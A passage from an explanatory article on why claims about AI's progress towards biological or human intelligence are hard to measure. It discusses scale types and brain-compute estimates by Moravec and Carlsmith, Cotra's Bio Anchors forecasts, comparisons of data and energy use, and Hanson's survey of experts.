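# How far AI has come compared with biological intelligence, and why the comparison is hard

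## What a statement about AI's progress towards biological intelligence means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people and other animals do with their minds. Biological intelligence is the ability to perceive, learn, remember, plan and act that evolution produced in animals, including humans. People who follow the field often want to know how far AI has come towards biological intelligence. The answer tends to be a single figure, such as "30 to 50 percent of the way", or a claim that AI has reached the level of one animal, such as an insect, a cat or a person.

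No published source seems to derive the range of 30 to 50 percent, and it is best read as one of several similar claims. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described himself in spring 2026 as "70 to 80% there", as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*. By "there" he meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. In September, a Chinese business-news report, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, attributed a figure of 80 percent to OpenAI executives. The chief executive of Google DeepMind instead compared current AI to a cat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*.

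Numerical statements about AI's progress towards biological intelligence estimate how far AI has come as a percentage of the distance to a biological reference point, usually a human adult.

### What goes into the percentage

The arithmetic behind any such estimate is short:

share covered = (AI now − start) ÷ (end − start)

Someone has to make four choices that the subject itself doesn't determine. The first three are the start, the end, and the unit for measuring all three quantities. The fourth is a rule for combining many scores into one, since intelligence shows up as many abilities.

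The starting point for measuring progress could be no ability at all, the programs of the 1950s, the simplest animal with a nervous system, or the score expected from blind guessing. Suppose people get 90 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and an AI system gets 60 percent. Measured from zero, the system has covered two thirds of the distance to the human score (60 ÷ 90). Measured from the 25 percent expected from guessing, it has covered 54 percent (35 ÷ 65).

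Human intelligence is harder to justify as the end point. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) concedes that a view of intelligence as a spectrum "grants no special status to the human brain", but still chooses human intelligence because nothing else known at the time was as versatile. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats it as one of many possible forms of general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the human level "is an arbitrary point".

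An arbitrary end point can still be useful if people state what it is. "Human level" means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on stated tasks, so a claim that omits either has no end point. The choice of group varies widely. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, one commentator's running tally, uses the median human. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which scores AI models on ten mental abilities, compares them with well-educated people. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and defined the "emerging" level as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the researchers did not specify the tasks, how many tasks make a system general, or how to establish the human baseline.

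The tasks required vary even more. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could grease a car and play office politics. OpenAI's charter specifies systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Brockman was talking about intellectual tasks that a person does on a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in the same season that AGI had already arrived, on a definition that an AI agent could meet by creating one app briefly worth a billion dollars. The countdown requires a machine with a body that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture. Although it includes these extra physical demands, the countdown stood at 97 percent in April 2026, when Buntz reported Brockman's figure of 70 to 80 percent. The two figures measure progress towards different end points, so averaging them would be meaningless.

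Some researchers think AI has already reached the end point of this progress. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, whose work Erika Johnson described for the University of California, set out three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that leading language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) meet the first two. They also argue that much of what people associate with human thought is an accident of evolution that intelligence does not require.

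The standard for intelligence also changes as AI improves. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard relates a friend's suggestion that a visitor from 1995 would probably call today's systems humanlike. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people downgrade each ability once a machine acquires it. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a mainly human ability to do tasks that are generally hard for computers and animals. Taken literally, that definition means a computer can never close the gap, because each task it masters stops counting towards intelligence.

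Money now depends on whether AI has reached AGI. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any OpenAI declaration that it has reached AGI. Public statements will be of little help to the panel. Huang and Brockman both said in September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a body of AGI researchers, notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

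"Biological intelligence" covers a wide range of abilities. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* contrasts the habit of treating AI as all-or-nothing with the degrees of intelligence that biologists find among animals. It also warns that an animal's performance in an experiment suggests its intelligence but doesn't establish the limit. Pigeons, dolphins and humans all have biological intelligence, so "forty percent of the way to biological intelligence" has no defined endpoint until the speaker picks a species. Most speakers mean an adult human without saying so.

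It is also unclear what one percentage point measures. The countdown rose from 95 to 96 in November 2025 on news of a model design that keeps learning after training, and from 97 to 98 in July 2026 on news of humanoid robots that could screw in a light bulb 36 percent of the time. These steps may be the same size, but it is hard to see how anyone would check.

Even when progress is measured with a countable quantity, the choice of scale can largely determine the answer. Suppose the distance to cover runs from one unit of some resource to a million, and AI has reached a thousand. AI has covered about 0.1 percent of the distance if we count units, but half of it if we count factors of ten, since it has taken three of the six steps.

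Finally, the figure depends on the rule for combining abilities. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives knowledge of meanings and dexterity as an example of two separate dimensions of intelligence. If a system is at 90 percent of human level on the first and 10 percent on the second, its ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, penalises imbalance and gives 30. If the weakest ability sets the score, the result is 10. The difference between the two averages alone covers the whole range of "30 to 50 percent".

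Real AI systems make this worse because they are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Brockman himself called current technology "very jagged". A pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic, could score 100 percent there or many millions, depending on whether scores are capped. Without a cap, one extreme strength can hide any number of failures, but a cap discards how far that strength exceeds human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google avoids a single score by treating level and generality as separate dimensions, as he explained to Musser. In his account, the calculator is high-level but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. AI Frontiers does combine its ten abilities into one score, and openly gives them equal weight. That choice is defensible, and readers who disagree can recalculate the score with different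 weights.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik would reject adding abilities into a single total. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", partly because more of one ability can mean less of another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same changeability makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a single total hides these trade-offs.

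### Three types of scale

Even if someone settles all four choices, the percentage may be meaningless, depending on the type of scale its numbers come from. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946, and three of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the winner takes first place whether they finish a second ahead or an hour ahead. An interval scale also has equal steps. A ratio scale adds a true zero, the point at which there is none of the thing being measured.

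Temperature shows the difference between the last two. A day at 20°C is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10°C, but it is not twice as hot. In Fahrenheit the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.36. The ratio changes because the zero on each scale is a convention. Zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, which still contains plenty of heat at that temperature. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful. The two days are about 293 and 283 kelvins, which makes the warmer one less than 4 percent hotter.

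Saying that AI has come a certain percentage of the way to human intelligence requires at least an interval scale. The scale doesn't need a true zero if the speaker names a starting point, because the percentage is one difference divided by another, and the arbitrary zero cancels out. For example, the temperature halfway between water's freezing and boiling points is the same whether it is calculated in Celsius (50°C) or Fahrenheit (122°F). People switch without noticing between this kind of claim and a stronger one, such as "AI has 40 percent of human intelligence." The stronger claim names no starting point, so it has to be measured from no intelligence at all, which requires a ratio scale.

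Neither wording works with an ordinal scale. If an insect, a cat and a human are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the cat is halfway from insect to human, but if they are numbered 1, 2 and 11, it is only a tenth of the way. Both sets of numbers record the same order, and the order gives no reason to prefer either set.

Intelligence may not have any kind of scale. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities "has never been earned". He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test" and offered this as a narrow starting point for discussing the tests. He also cites the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence and found no two in full agreement. The argument counts against a percentage of intelligence as such, but much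 less against a percentage of something narrower, because several properties of brains and machines have good units and true zeros.

### Four things people compare

Physical resources are the clearest case. Energy, computing operations, connections and training examples are all measured on ratio scales, so 20 watts is twice 10. A system can also be ahead on one resource and behind on another. A speaker on a panel at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that digital systems store much more knowledge in far fewer connections than brains do, but use so much energy that such a form of intelligence could not have evolved.

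Most people use "human level" to mean performance on tasks. The DeepMind ladder is based only on performance. Meredith Ringel Morris, its lead author, told Scientific American that her team deliberately looked at what a system can do and set aside how it does it. But a score may not imply the same things about a machine as about a person. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in the same article that this may not be true of a machine with the same score.

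The ability to learn new tasks is separate from skill at old ones. Part of it is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given performance. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Today's models train on a large part of the internet, but a model that needed all that data can still learn a new game efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels, according to AGI Society. Its overall score was 62.7 percent with the standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, so "AI now" in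 the formula needs as careful a definition as the two ends do.

Internal mechanism is how the system produces its behaviour. A Royal Society of Biology article, *AI versus the human brain*, divides AI researchers into scientists, who want a machine that thinks like a human, and technologists, who want to solve a hard problem by any method. Only the scientists need this comparison. Artificial neural networks, the basis of modern AI, were inspired by brain cells, but Čevora argues that any resemblance in how they tackle tasks comes from designers' decisions and does not show a shared underlying mechanism. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasises the variety of cells and the complexity of the networks in real brains. A chess program can beat every living player without working the way any of them do, so distance in mechanism and distance in performance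 can change independently. Claims that AI and brains are converging are therefore ambiguous, since the growing similarity could be in performance, internal representation or mechanism.

### Why forecasters want a percentage

If we knew how far AI had to go and how fast it was progressing, we could calculate when it would arrive. For example, if AI were 40 percent of the way to some end point and gaining five percentage points a year, it would arrive in twelve years. If the starting estimate were 30 to 50 percent, the same speed would give ten to fourteen years, which is a very narrow range for a question on which experts differ by decades.

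AI Frontiers takes a similar approach, but does more than divide the remaining gap by the rate of progress. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an overall score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. To predict a date, it estimates how quickly models are improving in each area where they fall short of well-educated people, and how hard each remaining barrier will be to overcome. It lists visual processing and continual learning as the biggest barriers. The difficulty estimates are necessary because the overall score doesn't show whether the missing 43 points will be easy to gain or depend on a single problem that nobody knows how to solve.

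Estimates of how fast AI is progressing are no more reliable than estimates of how far it has come. OpenAI went from announcing competence at grade-school mathematics to announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about three years. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues against extrapolating from this, tempting as it is, because learning gets harder the more one already knows. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. The answer matters for forecasts because progress that depends on spending slows when spending does. Measuring speed in points per year also assumes that all points are equal. An ordinal scale only ranks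 scores, so it can't give forecasters a speed to extrapolate, however many years of scores they have.

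## Comparing computing power, energy and training data with brains

Computing speed, energy and data all have units and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a chip has a tenth of a brain's computing power. But researchers can only estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, and serious estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

### Moravec's scale

The best-known early estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job was simple enough to program. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) gives the whole calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer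 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

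This works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admits this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as whole groups of neurons without simulating the individual cells.

Moravec's estimate also changed with his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls getting 10¹² in the early 1970s by counting switching operations. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

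Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to compare machines with animals. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) puts an insect at 1 MIPS and argues that the computing power available to AI programs stayed near that level from about 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper, but AI researchers went from sharing $10 million machines to using $10,000 workstations, so each program had hardly any more power. By 1997 personal computers had passed 100 MIPS. In 1999 Moravec forecast robots with lizard-like abilities by 2010 and human-like abilities by 2040.

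Moravec saw some confirmation of his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. That may be right, but nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently, and a third or a three-hundredth would also have sounded plausible.

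The ranking also works in only one direction. It shows how powerful a general-purpose computer would have to be to imitate an entity. Moravec rates people below a millionth of a MIPS at the reverse task, imitating a computer by doing its calculations. An "insect-level" computer can therefore calculate a million times faster than any human.

### Where a modern chip falls

By 2020 a single chip had reached Moravec's figure for a human. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists the V100, a graphics processor that then cost about $10,000, at up to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's specifications for its later H100 give about 10¹⁵ at the 16-bit precision common in AI, or ten times Moravec's figure. Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, but the difference matters little in a comparison this coarse.

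Moravec's forecast was right about hardware. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and the V100 was ten times faster than that.

A chip's place on Moravec's scale is a very poor guide to what it can do. A V100 does nothing without a program, labels photographs with an image classifier and writes paragraphs with a language model, but its place on the scale is the same in all three cases. Moravec's chart also had a second axis, for memory, which people tend to leave out when they repeat his ranking. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 million megabytes. An H100 equals ten humans on the axis for computing speed, but its 80,000 megabytes of main memory are less than a thousandth of the human figure.

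The objection that hardware is not software was already familiar. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Researchers in other areas of AI believed that their programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines would not obviously supply.

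Moravec replied that AI's pioneers had captured only the conscious part of human thought, and that the much larger unconscious part needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge. Hanson then asked whether he would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec calculated that if computing costs halved every year, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have human-level hardware in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, in effect conceding that hardware alone doesn't produce the programs.

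Machine learning has since weakened the objection, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knew how to write by hand. Moravec's belief that computing power determined how fast AI advanced looks better now than it did in 1998. However, training a model takes far more computation than running it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

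### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. He asked how much computing power would be *enough* to do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He measured computing power in floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per second, or FLOP/s.

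Asking how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain is different from asking how many FLOP/s the brain "has". Carlsmith compares the first question to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, and be fairly confident that this many is enough. This doesn't tell you the minimum number of bricks needed, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask how many bricks the steel bridge contains.

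Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that pass between cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Simple models need about one operation to represent the effect of one signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated.

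10¹³ signals × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ signals × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range again across 10¹¹ neurons. He expects learning and slower kinds of signalling, such as chemical messages that spread through tissue, to fit within that range.

The other methods work from a part of the brain, from physics, or from the traffic between cells.

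| Method in Carlsmith's report | Starting point | Result for the whole brain, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's figure for edge and motion detection | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | A neural network that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
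| Limit | The brain's 20 watts and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | About 7 × 10²¹ as a rough ceiling |
| Communication | Signal traffic compared with that in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The ranges in the two retina rows don't overlap, even though both are based on the same organ. Moravec's figure covers only detecting edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to different lighting. The neural networks reproduce more of the retina's behaviour, but they may use far more operations than necessary. Carlsmith then scales up from the retina to the whole brain by a factor of between 1,000 and a million, depending on whether he compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

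The visual-cortex estimate is weak for a different reason, because it depends on two inputs whose values Carlsmith describes as "very made-up". A good image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much computation, and that this kind of classification uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

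The limit method doesn't set a strict upper limit on the brain's computing, though it sounds more rigorous because it starts from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so the brain's 20 watts can power only a limited amount of that arithmetic. But the brain doesn't have to compute in anything like that way, so the limit may not apply to it.

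Neurons may do much more computation than these figures allow. Modelling the whole brain in the same way as one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, published in 2020, could take 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of the mechanistic range. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but is more persuaded by the arguments that his range is too high. Neurons are noisy and redundant, so a program may not need to model each one. The brain also evolved within tight limits on size and energy, and was never redesigned from scratch. And a neuron model that uses a lot of computation shows only that this much is enough, since a simpler model might produce the same behaviour.

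He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

The mechanistic range alone makes it hard to say how far AI has come. A V100 has ten times the computing power needed to match a brain at the low end of the range, but only a thousandth of what is needed at the high end.

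### From brains to a date

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work to ask how much computing it would take to *train* a system with human abilities, and when somebody could afford it. Her 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors" (biological anchors), forecast "transformative AI", meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this impact as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

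Her main anchor was a neural network that performs about as many operations per second as a brain. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of earlier training runs. She also had to account for how long each example lasts. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but a model learning to manage a project might have to work for days before getting any.

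training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

If the model runs at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 22 trillion examples (the median that one reader later quoted from Cotra's report), training takes about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with one-second examples and about 2 × 10³³ with day-long examples. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

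Cotra's highest anchor was evolution, measured as all the computation done by every nervous system that ever lived. If natural selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, the same amount should be enough to produce it again. The total is above 10⁴⁰ operations, nearly all of it from nematodes, tiny worms with very simple nervous systems and enormous populations. One human brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs only 10²⁴ operations.

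She weighted the anchors by plausibility and projected how quickly spending would grow, chip prices would fall and training methods would improve. Her median date was about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that removing the strange anchors and keeping only a brain-sized model and examples lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same result from less computation. Cotra assumed about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was nearer 200 percent. She relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then chose a slower rate to be cautious. She acknowledged in her report that she had done "very little research" on this part.

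Small differences in growth rate compound quickly. According to the review, the expected improvement from all sources was 3.6 times a year, and the actual improvement was 10.7 times. An improvement of twelve powers of ten, roughly the gap in question, takes about 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second. When John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

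Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, so any estimate of a chip's share of that power is uncertain by the same factor. The range affects a forecast date less. With growth of 10.7 times a year, each factor of ten takes about a year, so the date shifts by only about four years.

Critics had attacked the method from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No approach had done so by the time of the review, but his expectation that AI would arrive before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses, but only briefly mentioned algorithmic progress, the guess that turned out to matter most. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*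 defends the method as useful for setting outer limits on the date. That use is easier to defend, but most people remember the median estimate of 2050.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) soon revised the forecast to a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra now thought that automating AI research would be enough to trigger the rest of the transformation, which is a lower bar than automating nearly all remote work. This also made very long training examples seem less necessary. She had underestimated by a factor of almost ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and none of these changes came from new evidence about brains.

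Her 2026 forecasts make little use of comparisons with brains. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than a quarter. She also predicted that AI agents would be able to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a model released in February could already do this for tasks of about 12 hours. In August she judged that milestones across several fields were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

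Other forecasters have also moved away from comparisons with brains, which were a reasonable place to start when AI could do too little to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that estimates the computation still needed from the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### Words, bits and evolution

Comparisons of training data usually count words, and by that measure people look very efficient. Conversation runs at about 200 words a minute, according to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing. A child who heard non-stop talk for ten hours a day would take in about 440 million words in ten years. Real children hear much less.

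Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At Olin-Ammentorp's conversion of two tokens per word, that is 18 trillion words, or about 40,000 times the upper limit for a child. Models from 2026 were probably trained on at least as much.

But children also see, hear and touch things. In the discussion beneath *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits over a billion seconds. Another guessed that a token carries at most 20 bits. On those figures, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens hold about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, slightly less than a person has taken in by the age of 32. The 40,000-fold gap therefore disappears when both are measured in bits.

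Counting raw data doesn't settle how AI training compares with human learning. Most visual data is redundant, since one moment looks much like the next, while text carries far more useful information per bit. Rich sight and sound also can't be necessary for learning language, because Helen Keller learned it after losing her sight and hearing in infancy. A fair comparison would count useful information, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

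One could instead compare how much computation a brain and a model use to learn something new. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra does this with a Pokémon game that Anthropic's Fable model finished in about 50 hours, not very far from what she would expect of a typical ten-year-old. She puts the child's brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. In 50 hours the child's brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. Cotra concludes that the model learns the game significantly more efficiently. Her comparison leaves out what the child and the model had already learned, and it is at least as uncertain as Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

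The hardest thing to count is what a learner starts with. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a baby's brain, so perhaps evolution should count as part of human training. The usual reply is that a child can inherit very little information from that history. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain's synapses hold roughly a hundred thousand times more, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

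The genome could still matter far more than its size suggests if it specifies a very good way of learning. Its value would then lie in how much search it took to find. Moravec put that search at no more than 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, while Cotra's evolution anchor puts it above 10⁴⁰ operations. These estimates and the genome's size of a few billion bits measure evolution's contribution in three different units, with no way to convert between them.

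For a related reason, brain size may overstate how large an artificial network needs to be. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Developers can often get more text, but an animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or sensing twice as fast. Another reader of Cotra's update suggested that evolution may have compensated by making brains larger than their tasks require. If so, a much smaller artificial network trained on more text could match a brain.

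### Watts, joules and words

People often compare the power use of a human brain, about 20 watts, with that of one H100 chip, several hundred watts. Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, objects that this ignores how much work each does. At 20 watts, a brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, and a person speaks about 200 words in that time, which works out to 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used clearly less energy per word.

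Comparisons of energy per word depend on which energy is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts everything the brain uses while a person talks, including the energy for seeing and keeping the body alive, because a brain can't switch those functions off. That is reasonable, but it means someone who thinks in silence for an hour uses 72,000 joules and produces no words. Similarly, when a model writes out long reasoning before a short answer, the energy per word of the answer can be many times the energy per word generated.

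The models' advantage also depends on serving many users at once. To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's stored connection strengths out of memory, and it can use one such transfer for a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch:

energy per token ≈ (*m* × *b* + *k*) ÷ *b* = *m* + *k* ÷ *b*

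Here *m* is the amount of resources each additional request uses, and *k* is the fixed amount used to move the model from memory to the processor. If 50 users share a batch, each accounts for only a fiftieth of *k*, but larger batches make everyone wait longer for the next word. A brain handles one conversation at a time, yet it responds quickly and stays efficient because its memory sits in the same synapses that do the processing.

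Per operation, the brain is again more energy-efficient than most hardware. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.7 signals a second and divides by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall below the lower figure, though some that use very low-precision numbers approach or pass it. The comparison treats a synapse as performing one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp calls "undoubtedly reductive". If a synapse does more than that, the brain's lead is larger.

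| Unit | Human | AI hardware | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power while running | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts for one H100 | Human |
| Energy per word | About 6 joules | Distinctly less, when serving many users | AI |
| Operations per joule | 3.5 to 35 trillion | Below 3.5 trillion for most chips | Human, in most cases |
| Stored information | 59 to 590 terabytes | At most 0.288 terabytes on one chip | Human |
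| Energy spent learning | About 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years | Up to thousands of megawatt-hours for one large model | Human |

The energy figure for human learning covers the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, because people learn by moving around and trying things. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion adjustable connections, a small model by current standards. The largest training runs use a billion watt-hours or more, enough to raise over 40 people to age 25.

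But those 40 people would each have to learn everything separately. Moravec noted in 1998 that every customer's copy of a speech-recognition program was "born" fully educated, although the original had taken months or years to train. Developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it. Training one human takes far fewer resources than training one model, but with enough copies in use, the training resources per copy can fall arbitrarily far below what a human needs.

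## Asking experts what share of the distance has been covered

Another way to get a percentage is to ask people who have worked for years in a field of AI how far it has come. They know which problems were hard when they started and which still are, and they can judge abilities that have no physical unit. But nobody can check an answer like "5 percent" by measurement, and the dates that forecasters derive from such answers differ by centuries.

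### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec about hardware, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, about twenty years after his first paper on the subject. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level abilities in those twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found about 27 percent of its sentences true, and thought that 8 percent described an important event in the video.

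A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with his estimate. Between 2012 and 2017 he put the same question to about 15 experts, mostly at conferences and workshops. He asked how far their own subfield had come in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities.

The typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the distance. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, the ability to see that two different situations share a structure. Murray Shanahan said 10 percent for knowledge representation, storing facts so that a program can reason with them. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping, and Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5 percent for explanations that people can understand. Claire Cardie gave a higher figure, 20 percent, for language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction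 (finding a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes) had passed human level more than twenty years earlier.

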